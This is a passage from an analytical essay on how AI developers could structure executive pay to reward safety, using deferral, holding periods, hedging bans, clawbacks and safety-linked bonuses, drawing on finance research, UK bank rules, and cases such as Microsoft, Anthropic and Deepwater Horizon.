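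Neither result proves that shareholders eventually lost money. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) therefore studies share buybacks and acquisitions, whose later returns are easier to interpret. When equity vesting was one standard deviation higher, the chance that a company bought back shares in a given quarter rose by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 37.5%. The chance that it announced a merger or acquisition rose by 0.6 points, against an average of 15.8%.

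More vesting equity was also associated with higher returns around an acquisition or buyback and lower returns later. For acquisitions, annualised returns were 1.47% higher over the two quarters around the announcement, then 0.79% lower in the first year afterwards and 0.62% lower in the fourth. For buybacks, returns were lower for two years. Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares soon after announcing a buyback, which they would have had less reason to do if they thought the shares were cheap.

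One example in the study is Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought its closest competitor in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock before the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust case in January 2013. Bazaarvoice had to give up the acquired company, and its shares fell below $7. Internal messages showed that executives had wanted to eliminate their main rival, so they probably knew that a lawsuit was likely. Outside analysts had not raised the risk. Managers at an AI developer may similarly know about weak security long before the people who buy their shares do.

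All this evidence concerns pay that is about to become available. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) studied shareholder votes on making pay more long-term. They used a regression discontinuity on 808 proposals from 1997 to 2012 to compare narrow wins with narrow losses. Only 65 votes fell within five percentage points of the threshold. A narrow win raised the share price by 1.14% on the day of the meeting, relative to a narrow loss. Profitability dipped slightly in the following year and later rose, while research spending and patents increased.

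The votes did not bind the board, so actually changing pay may have a larger effect than these figures suggest. But Flammer and Bansal warn against applying the results to companies without activist shareholders, and founder-controlled Anthropic is very different from the companies they studied.

More research spending also doesn't necessarily mean more safety, because an AI developer could spend the extra money on more powerful models rather than safety tests. After the votes, companies filed riskier patents, with more big successes and more failures. They also scored higher on an index of how well companies treat staff, customers, the environment and society. That second result is closer to what a safety designer wants, but the index counts good practices without deducting anything for harm.

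In Gopalan and colleagues' model, long-term pay could instead make executives more cautious. An executive whose pay is all long-term chooses long projects but avoids risky ones, because the executive dislikes risk more than shareholders do. Shareholders lose from this, so in the model they do better with a mix of short-term and long-term pay. Someone mainly worried about accidents might accept more caution than shareholders want. No study described here measured accidents or safety spending, so it is uncertain which effect would be stronger at an AI developer.

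### Holding shares after vesting and after leaving

A board can let an executive's shares vest, so that the executive owns them, and still forbid their sale for several years. Edmans, Fang and Huang note that the UK's revised Corporate Governance Code raised the minimum period for executives' shares from three years to five in 2018. They also cite the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, who want companies to lock up a chief executive's shares for the long term. Vesting usually creates a tax bill, so a holding rule has to let people sell enough shares to pay it.

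Some boards instead require executives to own shares worth a certain multiple of their salary. Executives can sell everything above that amount, so the rule would barely affect a founder. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now has a salary of $1.4 million. If the multiple were ten, he would have to keep only $14 million of a holding worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A rule that executives keep half their shares would require him to keep about $10 billion.

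The treatment of unvested shares when people leave can make it harder either to retain staff or to keep them concerned about later harm. If leavers forfeit the shares, staff have a reason to stay, but those who have left lose nothing if an accident happens. Letting leavers keep the shares until the original vesting date gives them something to lose, but they can join a rival without forfeiting them.

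A board can encourage people both to stay and to consider long-term results by setting separate dates for vesting and sale. Shares could vest over four years, which rewards people for staying, but nobody could sell before year ten, whether or not they still worked there. Someone planning to leave in year four would have a financial reason to approve a safety measure that benefits the company in year eight. The standard formula for pay duration would still give this package only 1.9 years, because it counts the time until shares vest and ignores later limits on selling them.

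### Hedging and who the rules cover

A holding rule fails if executives can pass the risk to someone else. An executive with $50 million of locked-up shares could pay a bank for a contract that makes up any loss if the price falls. The executive would then lose almost nothing in a disaster, however long the lock-up lasted. Borrowing against the shares has a similar effect if the lender can claim only the shares when the executive defaults.

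A ban on such deals therefore has to last as long as the holding period, including after someone leaves the company, and cover more than stock-exchange contracts. Dina (2026) reports in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* that people could bet on Anthropic's share price before the shares began trading, using perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a price and have no expiry date.

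Vesting and holding rules should cover everyone who can greatly change the company's risk. Gerut notes that Anthropic counts only two of its seven co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, as executive officers. The others include its chief compute officer and chief science officer, so a rule limited to executive officers would miss them. But a ten-year wait for every employee would be too broad, because a junior engineer has little influence over whether a disaster happens and may need the money to buy a home.

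### What Anthropic and SpaceX do

Anthropic pays its co-founders equally. Each holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. In 2026 it gave Dario and Daniela Amodei about 2.9 million restricted stock units (RSUs) and 1.4 million options each. The RSUs vest in quarterly instalments over several years after the listing, as long as they stay at the company.

Those awards come to less than 2% of what each Amodei already holds, so changing the vesting schedule would hardly affect the founders' horizon, which depends much more on when they sell their other shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the October filing listed all seven as selling shareholders. But even if the founders had sold all of the $1.9 billion of existing shares in the offering, they would have given up less than 1.5% of their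 combined holding.

Many founders keep their shares because they would lose votes by selling. Anthropic's founders don't have that reason, because their separate voting share keeps its majority however much stock they sell. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who waits to give could still care about the share price, since a fall would reduce the value of the gift.

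Other staff could sell shares from the first day, up to 10% of their holdings according to Dina. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the limit at 315 million shares for current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, though nobody outside the company knows how many were sold. The remaining shares are under lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a time after a listing, which ends in stages over the next year. Holders, including outside investors, can sell about 1.3 billion more shares between 15 December and 2 February. They can sell a further 1.7 billion shortly after the company's annual results, which gives the owners of those shares a reason to want the results to look good.

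Selling early is often sensible for an individual employee. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in Cerebras, an AI chip company, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt staff who had kept theirs. People with most of their savings in one company have good reason to diversify, and a holding rule stops them from doing so.

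xAI's parent, SpaceX, took a very different approach to Elon Musk's pay. In the months before its listing in June 2026, it gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both depend on the company reaching targets for its market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. If Musk meets all the goals, the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion, Gerut reports.

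None of the conditions Gerut describes at Anthropic or SpaceX concerns safety, although one of them, a colony on Mars, is a very long-term goal. Anthropic's RSUs require the Amodeis to stay at the company, while Musk's shares require growth and engineering feats. A safety failure would reduce the value of these awards only if it lowered the share price, led to a recipient losing their job, or kept SpaceX from meeting a target.

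### How long awards can fail

An award that pays out only above a certain valuation can encourage recklessness, however long the wait. Suppose the imaginary $400 billion developer promises its chief executive a block of shares in year ten if the company is then worth at least $1.2 trillion. A careful plan would make the company worth $1.1 trillion for certain. A faster plan has a 50% chance of making it worth $1.4 trillion and a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys it. Owners would prefer the careful plan, because the company would be worth only $700 billion on average under the faster one. But the chief executive would get nothing under the careful plan, and so has a reason to choose the faster one. Ordinary shares with the same ten-year wait would give the chief executive a reason to choose the careful plan.

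Musk's existing stake in SpaceX gives him something to lose as well, which weakens this effect. Ordinary shares also reward growth, so a long wait for them doesn't remove the pressure to race. Adding a safety condition to the award could help if the board can find a good measure of safety.

Deferring pay also makes it more expensive. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* argues that risk-averse managers will probably demand more pay if they have to bear risk for longer. FCLTGlobal's *The CEO Shareholder* adds chief executives' own discount rates to the pay duration formula, because these often differ from the company's.

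Suppose an executive expects the shares to return 10% a year but wants 15% because so much of their money is in one company, and has a 5% chance each year of leaving and forfeiting the award. The executive would value a share that vests in ten years at about 38% of today's price, so the board would have to grant 2.6 shares to match one that could be sold today. If the shares had already vested but could not be sold for ten years, the executive would not lose them by leaving and would value each at about 64% of today's price. The board would then need to grant about 1.6 shares, which is another reason to separate vesting from sale.

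In the S&P 1500 data, executives with longer pay durations earned more in total. But larger companies also used longer pay durations, and they tend to pay more anyway, so the longer wait may explain only part of the difference.

Competition for staff can make long vesting and holding periods hard to sustain. A developer that asks researchers to wait ten years to sell their shares has to compete with others that let them sell within months. A researcher who expects AI to transform the economy within five years may care little about a payment in year ten. A rival can also offer recruits enough money to replace the unvested shares they would give up by leaving. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen cite evidence that chief executives are more likely to leave when their equity vests, so several senior people could leave at once if their large awards vest on the same date.

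Making executives forfeit unvested shares when they are dismissed can shorten their horizon. In a model by the accounting scholar Volker Laux, chief executives prop up short-term results because they fear losing their jobs and their unvested shares. The same fear could stop an employee from objecting to an unsafe release. A board can reduce this problem by letting people it dismisses keep their shares but not sell them before the original sale date, except in cases of serious misconduct, when they would forfeit them.

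If the feared harm comes before the shares vest, the executive loses money automatically as the share price falls. The board can also cancel the unvested shares if the contract allows it, which is called malus. But the executive can lose no more than the value of the award, and the price may hardly move if the harm falls on outsiders. The board might also undo the penalty by granting new shares to retain an executive whose old ones had become worthless. If the harm appears only after the executive has sold the shares, the company needs a clawback to recover the money.

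## Writing clawbacks that reach harms found years later

Malus and clawback both reduce an executive's pay after the work is done, but malus puts the company in a much stronger position. The company still holds the money, so it can refuse to pay, and an executive who objects has to sue. With a clawback, the company has to sue to recover money it has already paid, which the executive may have spent or moved abroad.

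Suppose a board wants to take away a $10 million award, has a 60% chance of winning in court and would spend $2 million on lawyers. With malus, it keeps $6 million on average, or $4 million after legal fees. With a clawback, if it can collect only half of what the court orders, it recovers $3 million on average, or $1 million after legal fees. Many boards would not sue for that amount, and executives know it. But malus can only reach a harm found in year eight if the pay is still deferred then.

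### What the law already requires

Most US listed companies have a clawback policy because Rule 10D-1 requires one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, adopted the rule in 2022. Nearly all listed companies had to comply by 1 December 2023, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards* (2023).

The policy applies when a company has to correct its past accounts, which is called a restatement. Suppose an executive received a $5 million bonus based on reported profits, but would have received only $3 million based on the corrected profits. The company must recover the other $2 million, even if someone else made the mistake. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) explains that the executive would not have received the money if the accounts had been correct.

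UK banks face much broader rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies them to "material risk-takers", meaning staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's safety. The Bank of England's *Remuneration* (2025) sets out what the PRA expects.

| | US Rule 10D-1 | UK rules for larger banks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement of the accounts | Misbehaviour, serious error, a sharp fall in performance, or a serious failure of risk management, even without a loss |
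| Fault | Irrelevant | The bank weighs each person's responsibility, including that of people who should have known |
| How far back | Three financial years | Seven years, or up to ten for senior managers |
| Amount | Whatever exceeds the correct pay | A judgement based on losses, fines, harm to customers and other effects |
| People | Current and former executive officers | Material risk-takers, including those who have left |
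| Pay held back | None | 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, for at least four years |

The ten-year limit applies to cases where a regulator's proceedings are still open, as CMS Law-Now (2015) explained when the UK was extending the rules.

Within its narrow scope, the US rule is hard to escape. Under the SEC's *Exchange Act Rule*, independent directors can waive recovery only if they find it impracticable, for example because outside help with recovery would cost more than the sum at stake. The company also can't insure executives against a clawback or reimburse them afterwards, as Business Law Today's *SEC Adopts Rules for Mandatory Clawback Policies* (2022) points out.

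But the US rule would do almost nothing about unsafe AI. Suppose a developer's executives skimp on security, meet a profit target and collect their bonuses, and thieves then steal a model. The company did make that profit, so its accounts need no restatement and the rule wouldn't recover the bonuses.

The rule also covers only pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Long Awaited Clawback Rules*. Dario and Daniela Amodei's new restricted stock units vest if the two stay at Anthropic, so the units appear to fall outside the rule. The rule probably does cover Elon Musk's SpaceX awards, which depend on the company's market value, because the SEC decided against exempting pay tied to the share price. But an accident still wouldn't trigger the rule.

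A restatement trigger could even make safety slightly worse. It makes accounting tricks riskier for an executive who is about to miss a target, but cutting real spending is no riskier than before, and most finance chiefs in the 2005 survey said they would do that.

An AI developer could copy three features of the UK guidance. Under it, banks should stop awards from vesting while they investigate the person concerned. They can reduce pay from other years if none is left from the year of the failure. They can also act before they know the full cost of a failure and adjust the amount later.

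### Why the UK shortened deferral

Until October 2025, the most senior UK bankers had to wait up to seven years for their deferred bonuses, and then another six to twelve months before selling any shares they received, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). The regulators first proposed cutting the seven years to five, then settled on four for all material risk-takers. Bonuses can now also vest in instalments from the first year, whereas vesting for some senior managers previously began only in year three.

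The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) gives the reasons for shortening deferral. In the PRA's analysis, 70% of the bad outcomes from risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. Most other countries with such rules have shorter deferral periods, and the regulators wanted UK banks to compete for staff on similar terms. They also thought a single deferral period would be simpler, and that banks might pay more in bonuses and less in salary if bonuses became more attractive. They left clawback periods unchanged.

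The reform greatly reduces the money a bank can withhold. Under the old rules, the bank deferred £600,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus. If that vested in five equal yearly instalments from year three, £360,000 was still unpaid four and a half years after the award. Under the new minimum, the bank defers £468,000 and has paid all of it by the end of year four. If the bank finds a problem after that, it has to rely on a clawback or on newer bonuses the manager has not yet received.

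The 70% figure is probably too high, because any such count leaves out the slow-to-surface problems that nobody has found yet. AI developers also have no comparable record. If a harm is equally likely to surface in each of the ten years after a decision, a three-year window catches 30% of cases, the UK's four-year deferral catches 40%, and a seven-year window catches 70%.

### When forced deferral backfires

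*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) shows why making executives wait longer for their pay may not make them take more care. In the paper's model, shareholders want too little care because the government would rescue the bank's lenders if the bank failed. A regulator can set a minimum wait, but this doesn't change what shareholders want, and they can respond by changing the rest of the contract.

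The manager in the model decides once how carefully to manage risk, and receives a bonus on a set date if the bank has survived until then. The later the date, the more the bank's survival depends on that care. But waiting is costly, because the manager discounts the future more heavily than the shareholders do. The manager chooses a given level of care when:

**(value of the bonus to the manager) × (proportional rise in the chance of surviving to the payment date from a little more care) = (manager's cost of a little more care)**

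Shareholders who want more care can therefore pay a bigger bonus or pay it later. If other employers compete hard for managers, the job market sets the value of the whole pay package, so shareholders get more care by paying later. A rule that slightly lengthens the wait then makes contracts that induce little care more expensive, because those would have paid out early. Contracts that induce more care already pay late enough to be unaffected, so shareholders respond by choosing more care.

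If managers have poor alternatives, the effect of a minimum wait before payment depends on how quickly evidence of carelessness builds up. Suppose the risk of failure is the same every year and the manager's discount rate is 25 percentage points above the shareholders'. It is then cheapest for shareholders to pay in year four, however much care they want, so a minimum wait slightly longer than four years would not change the level of care.

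In the model, a long enough wait before the bonus is paid always leads to less care. Suppose shareholders need a bonus worth $1 million to the manager to get moderate care and one worth $4 million to get high care. If the manager's discount rate is 10 percentage points above theirs, a ten-year wait multiplies the cost of either bonus by about 2.7. That adds $1.7 million to the cost of moderate care and $6.9 million to that of high care, so shareholders settle for less care.

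A clawback on bonuses achieves nothing in this model, because shareholders already make the bonus depend on survival and can move pay into salary, which the clawback doesn't cover. A clawback that also covered salary could help, but only where competition for managers is strong.

Moderate deferral works best when firms compete fiercely for senior people, as frontier AI developers do. But the manager in the model loses the bonus only if the whole bank fails. An AI developer could survive a disaster that mostly harmed outsiders, and its executives would keep their bonuses unless the contract named that kind of harm as a trigger. Hoffmann and colleagues also think pay rules treat a symptom. Capital rules reduce the underlying problem by making shareholders put more of their own money at risk. For AI developers, liability and compulsory insurance would have a similar effect.

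### What happened at UK banks

Pay at UK banks changed in some of the ways the theory predicts. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, studied six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. In 2016 the UK lengthened bonus deferral for some senior staff but not others, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Total pay rose more for the affected staff. Banks had also been deferring more than the law required, by about 5% of the bonus on average, and this extra nearly halved for the affected staff. Some of the rise in pay may have had other causes, such as promotions or a regime introduced the same year that made senior managers personally accountable. But pay also rose for affected staff whom that regime didn't cover.

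They found a clearer shift under the bonus cap, which limited bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. Staff close to the 200% limit received faster rises in fixed pay, and their total pay did not grow noticeably more slowly. Banks had moved some of these employees' pay into allowances that clawbacks could not reach, although only about 4% of the staff studied were that close to the limit. The UK abolished the cap in October 2023. Large banks' recent pay proposals show a return to bigger bonuses relative to fixed pay, according to ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers Remuneration Rules Update* (2025). Clawbacks should therefore reach more of total pay.

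It is harder to tell whether the rules made banks safer. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, examined the UK's first pay code for banks, from 2010, which deferred at least half of bonuses for at least three years. Companies' contribution to risk across the financial system and their exposure to that risk both rose after 2010, but less at banks than at other UK companies. Chief executives were also more likely to leave voluntarily at banks than at other companies. Banks faced many other reforms after the financial crisis, so the pay code may not be the only reason risk rose less there.

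An earlier draft of the study covered 2,470 executives at 532 companies from 2006 to 2012, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016). The seven-year clawback came later, so the findings concern deferral and provide little evidence about recovering money. The draft also found that the affected banks' shares rose 5% in the three days around the code's announcement. That fits poorly with the model above, in which a binding pay rule can only cost shareholders money. Perhaps bank executives had been taking risks that shareholders disliked.

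### Pay that behaves like debt

A board can also choose pay that automatically loses value if the company fails. Shares can keep gaining value as the company succeeds, without limit, so they can reward a gamble. A debt-like payment, such as a pension that the company has promised but not insured, stays the same if the company does very well and shrinks or disappears if it goes bankrupt. Hoffmann and colleagues note that Alex Edmans and Qi Liu proposed combining shares with debt-like pay in 2010, and that others have suggested tying a bank chief's pay to the price of insurance against the bank's default.

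The early release described in the section on losses shows how much debt-like pay a board might need. The $400 billion developer had a 99% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 1% chance of being wiped out. An executive with $10 million in shares gains $395,000 on average if the release goes ahead. With $10 million in an uninsured pension instead, the executive loses $100,000 on average and should refuse the release. An even split still leaves an average gain of about $150,000. The pension would have to make up about 80% of the package before the executive had reason to refuse, and few people would join a fast-growing developer on those terms.

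Debt-like pay also doesn't penalize executives for harms that leave the company solvent. A board could write its own trigger for such harms, for example by cancelling part of an executive's deferred pay if someone steals a frontier model. UK banks already do something similar by paying part of bonuses, where possible, in bonds that convert into shares or lose value when the bank gets into trouble.

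### What AI developers have now

Alphabet, SpaceX and, since its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, Anthropic must all have a clawback policy that meets the US minimum. OpenAI is private, so the rule doesn't apply to it. It is unclear whether any of the four also makes pay recoverable after a safety failure. Rule 10D-1 requires companies to attach their clawback policy to their annual report, so Anthropic's first report as a listed company should show whether it does. Outsiders could soon learn less about executive pay in general, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed to cut what most listed companies must disclose about it (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026)).

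A developer is free to go further. Guidance on the UK's code for listed companies suggests clawback triggers such as misconduct, serious reputational damage and corporate failure, according to Bvalco's *2024 UK Corporate Governance Code*. These are closer to what an AI developer needs, but the "serious reputational damage" trigger would penalize an executive for bad publicity and would not cover a dangerous failure that stayed secret.

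### A clause for the imaginary developer

A clause for the $400 billion developer could read as follows:

1. This clause covers everyone who can approve the training, release or security arrangements of a frontier model. It applies for ten years after each decision, including after the person leaves.
2. A person breaches this clause by breaking a written safety commitment or failing to act on a serious warning, even if no harm has followed.
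3. An independent panel hears the person and decides whether a breach is more likely than not.
4. An outside custodian holds half of each share award for ten years. The person owns these shares but cannot sell, pledge or hedge them.
5. A person who commits a breach loses the held shares from that year's award. Someone who promptly reports their own breach loses only a tenth of the award. Someone who hides a breach or an incident loses the whole award, and the company will sue for any part it does not hold.
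6. The company will not insure anyone against these losses or make up for them with new awards.
7. Criticising the company in public or reporting it to a regulator is never a breach.

What triggers a clawback matters more than the length of the window. Suppose an executive with a $9 million share award, of which the custodian holds $4.5 million, considers skipping a security check. There is a 5% chance that this leads to a serious harm in the next ten years, and a 60% chance that the panel then finds a breach. If the clause applied only after a harm, the executive would expect to lose $135,000 with a ten-year window and about $40,000 with a three-year one. If the clause covers the skipped check itself, auditors find half of all such lapses, and the panel is just as likely to find a breach, the expected loss is $1.35 million, ignoring any fall in the share price. The clause can therefore deter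 carelessness, but it can't compensate victims of the worst harms, which cost far more than any executive is paid.

A board that punishes lapses without waiting for harm has to define a lapse precisely, because the panel will struggle to apply vague written commitments. But the company will be tempted to weaken strict commitments before a release, so the clause should require the panel to judge each decision by the commitments in force when work on the model began.

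"More likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in civil courts. A higher standard would let most people off, because memories fade and messages disappear over ten years, while a lower one would make it too easy for a board to punish someone it disliked.

A clawback would be harder to block if the contract named an outside arbitrator in advance. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed the panel instead, and Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the Trust, the people the clause covers could prevent its use.

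### Tracing harm, leavers and hidden incidents

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and a harm found in year eight may result from dozens of small decisions. UK banks deal with this by writing down what each senior manager is responsible for. A developer releasing a model could have a named person sign for every known risk that remains. Without that record, the panel would have to reconstruct the decision from old messages, and would probably blame whoever wrote most openly about the danger.

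When a failure is widespread, UK banks may cut bonuses across a whole business unit. That avoids having to trace the failure to individuals, but it punishes careful people along with careless ones and gives everyone in the unit a reason to keep quiet.

Clawbacks are harder to enforce against people who have left. The US rule covers former executive officers, while UK banks decide case by case whether it is reasonable to pursue someone who has left. If a new employer replaces pay that a banker loses by moving, the UK rules make the replacement award subject to malus and clawback too. A single AI developer can't impose such terms on its competitors. Holding the shares with a custodian helps, because the company can take them back wherever the person now works. A rival could still promise to cover the loss, but that would be an open-ended commitment to pay for someone else's safety failures.

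Any penalty for incidents gives people a reason to hide them. Suppose the executive with the $9 million award learns in year three that the skipped check let thieves in, and thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone else will find out. If the penalty were $4.5 million whether the executive reported the theft or someone else discovered it, reporting would cost $4.5 million, while hiding it would cost $1.8 million on average. Under the clause, reporting costs $0.9 million and hiding costs $3.6 million on average.

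However, that sum leaves out the executive's other shares. If the news would cut the share price by 5%, an executive with $100 million of stock would lose $5 million by reporting the theft, far more than the clause can offset. A founder with $20 billion of stock would lose $1 billion. Executives with that much to lose shouldn't control whether an incident becomes known, so security staff need a way to report directly to the panel or a regulator.

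## Tying executive pay to safety measures

Malus and clawback let a board take pay away after it finds a failure. A board can also announce in advance that part of an executive's pay will depend on safety, which the board scores every year. This gives the executive a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, but only about things the board can measure within the year.

### How the bonus works

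The board picks a measure, such as the number of security breaches, and sets a target. It also gives the measure a weight, which is the share of the bonus that depends on it. Meeting the target usually earns a score of 100%, and doing much better may earn 200%. Some boards add a gate, a condition the executive must meet to receive any bonus. Most boards also keep discretion to change the final bonus.

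**Bonus = target bonus × gate (0 or 1) × sum of (weight × score)**

Microsoft's pay plan shows how much money is at stake when a safety measure has a typical weight. In 2023, hackers linked to China read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and government reviewers blamed avoidable errors by the company. In 2024, Microsoft promised to tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security. Its 2025 proxy statement to shareholders sets out the terms for its chief executive, Satya Nadella, for the year to June 2025.

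| Part of target pay | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| Cash bonus: finance | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus: security | $0.75 million | The board's judgement |
| Cash bonus: products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | The board's judgement |
| Shares | $50 million | Revenue growth, then returns compared with other large companies |

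Security performance determined 1.25% of Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's target pay. The board scored that performance at 140% of target, which earned him $1.05 million. His total pay was $96.5 million, mostly in shares, Windows Central reported.

One more percentage point of revenue growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would have earned him shares worth about $1.2 million at their grant-date prices, more than he received for security. Azure revenue grew 34.6% on the plan's measure, against a target of 36.8%, and the extra point would have raised the payout on that measure by about 6.6 points. The measure has a 35% weight, and each year's result counts towards a third of each of three overlapping $50 million awards.

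A multiplier can also increase the number of shares by up to half if Microsoft's three-year return beats those of most companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The award that finished in June 2025 received the maximum increase, which added shares worth about $27 million at the grant-date price.

Nadella's plan had no security gate. A gate on the cash bonus would have put the full $9.6 million at risk, about nine times as much as the security score did. But an executive who fails a gate in the second month has no bonus left to protect for the rest of the year, and one who might fail it has a strong reason to hide the evidence.

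A board's discretion can also change pay by more than the formula does. At Nadella's request, the board roughly halved his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. This cost him more than $5 million, though his total pay that year was still $79 million.

The board's published reasons for the 140% score mostly describe work done. For example, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security programme and helped more than 700 rural hospitals with their defences. The proxy statement gives no numerical security target, so shareholders can't check whether 140% was generous. In July 2025, the month after the scored year ended, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into organisations around the world. An annual score can't count harm that happens after the year ends, even when the flaw existed during the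 year.

### Why strong pay for one task can harm another

Giving safety more weight in executive pay can make things worse if the measure covers only part of the job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher who earns more when pupils' test scores rise spends less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

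In a simple version of their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a rate α₁ for measured results on the first task and α₂ for those on the second. Effort is equally tiring on either task, so its cost C depends only on the total. The employee will work on both tasks only when:

**α₁ = α₂ = extra cost of a little more total effort**

If one rate is higher, the employee does better by spending every hour on that task. Suppose the employer can't measure the second task at all, so α₂ has to be zero. Any positive α₁ then draws all effort away from the second task. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best choice is to set α₁ to zero as well and pay a flat salary, even if it can measure the first task perfectly. This works because people will do some work without a bonus, and when neither task pays extra, they are willing to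 divide their time as the employer asks.

Suppose a manager at an AI developer willingly works 50 hours a week on a flat salary, half on improving evaluation scores and half on looking for rare ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The manager would need $20 to work one more hour, $40 for the next, and so on up to $200 for the tenth. If the company offers $200 for every hour's worth of improvement in the scores, the manager works 60 hours a week but spends all of them on the scores and none on looking for catastrophic risks.

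Paying executives for the absence of catastrophes instead would give them little reason to be careful if catastrophes are rare anyway. Suppose careful work halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.1%. With a $10 million bonus for every year without one, a careful manager would earn only $10,000 more per year on average than a careless manager, who would also collect the bonus in 998 years out of 1,000.

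The model is exaggerated in one respect, since many people who work on AI safety care about it for its own sake and would not drop it entirely for a bonus. Work on one task may also help with the other, because a good test for dangerous abilities can reveal a route to catastrophe. In that case, paying for one task encourages some work on the other. The danger of rewarding a score is greatest when a team can raise it without learning anything about the risk.

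Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing work into jobs by how easily the employer can measure it. A developer could give its sales staff strong bonuses and pay a flat salary to the people who decide whether a model is safe to release. A chief executive has to do both kinds of work, so their analysis implies weaker rewards for growth. Cutting Nadella's $50 million growth award might protect security more than doubling a $0.75 million bonus.

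### Safety bonuses in oil, mining and aviation

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Safety counted for a quarter of the company's formula for executives' annual bonuses, and was measured by the rate of recorded injuries and how severe incidents could have been. In its next proxy statement, Transocean called 2010 its "best year in safety performance", and it paid executives safety bonuses for that result. After a public outcry, the executives gave those bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

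A company's injury rate can improve even in a year with a deadly disaster. The rate is usually the number of recorded injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. It counts a death the same as a broken finger, so at a company with 18,000 full-time staff, 11 deaths add only about 0.06. A campaign to prevent falls and cut hands could easily lower the rate by more than that.

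An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Federal investigators found that managers had relied on low injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe, while the equipment that held explosive chemicals deteriorated. The bonus plan used the injury rate as its safety measure and gave much more weight to cutting costs. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting harmful chatbot replies, which are common and easy to record, and treating a decline as a sign that its most dangerous models are secure.

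Rewards for low injury rates can also discourage people from reporting injuries. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office found little conclusive research on how often this happens, but the experts it consulted warned that bonuses based on injury rates could discourage reporting. A team that would lose its bonus over one injury may press the injured colleague not to report it.

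After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, federal investigators found that its owner, Massey Energy, had kept two sets of records. Staff had recorded hazards in an internal book but left them out of the official book that inspectors read. Investigators did not trace this extreme case of concealment to a safety bonus, but a bonus based on the official book would have rewarded it.

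Boeing gave safety a much heavier weight after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. It made safety and quality 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division, where financial results had previously made up three-quarters. The change applies to ordinary staff as well as executives. Its effect is hard to isolate, because US regulators limited production of the 737 MAX after the accident and Boeing replaced its chief executive later that year. Senior executives also earn most of their pay in shares, so 60% of the bonus is a much smaller part of their potential pay.

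### Evidence from environmental and social targets

Few studies look at safety bonuses alone, but several examine pay linked to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which often include staff safety. In *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (2019), Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor report that the share of S&P 500 companies using this kind of pay rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013. Companies that adopted it went on to have lower emissions, more environmental patents and a higher market value.

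In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach and colleagues studied listed companies in many countries. They also found that environmental and social results improved after companies tied executives' pay to ESG targets, but financial results did not. Companies choose when to adopt these targets, and a board that has just decided to cut emissions may change executives' pay and buy cleaner equipment in the same year. Neither study can fully rule out that such decisions, rather than the change in pay, caused the improvement.

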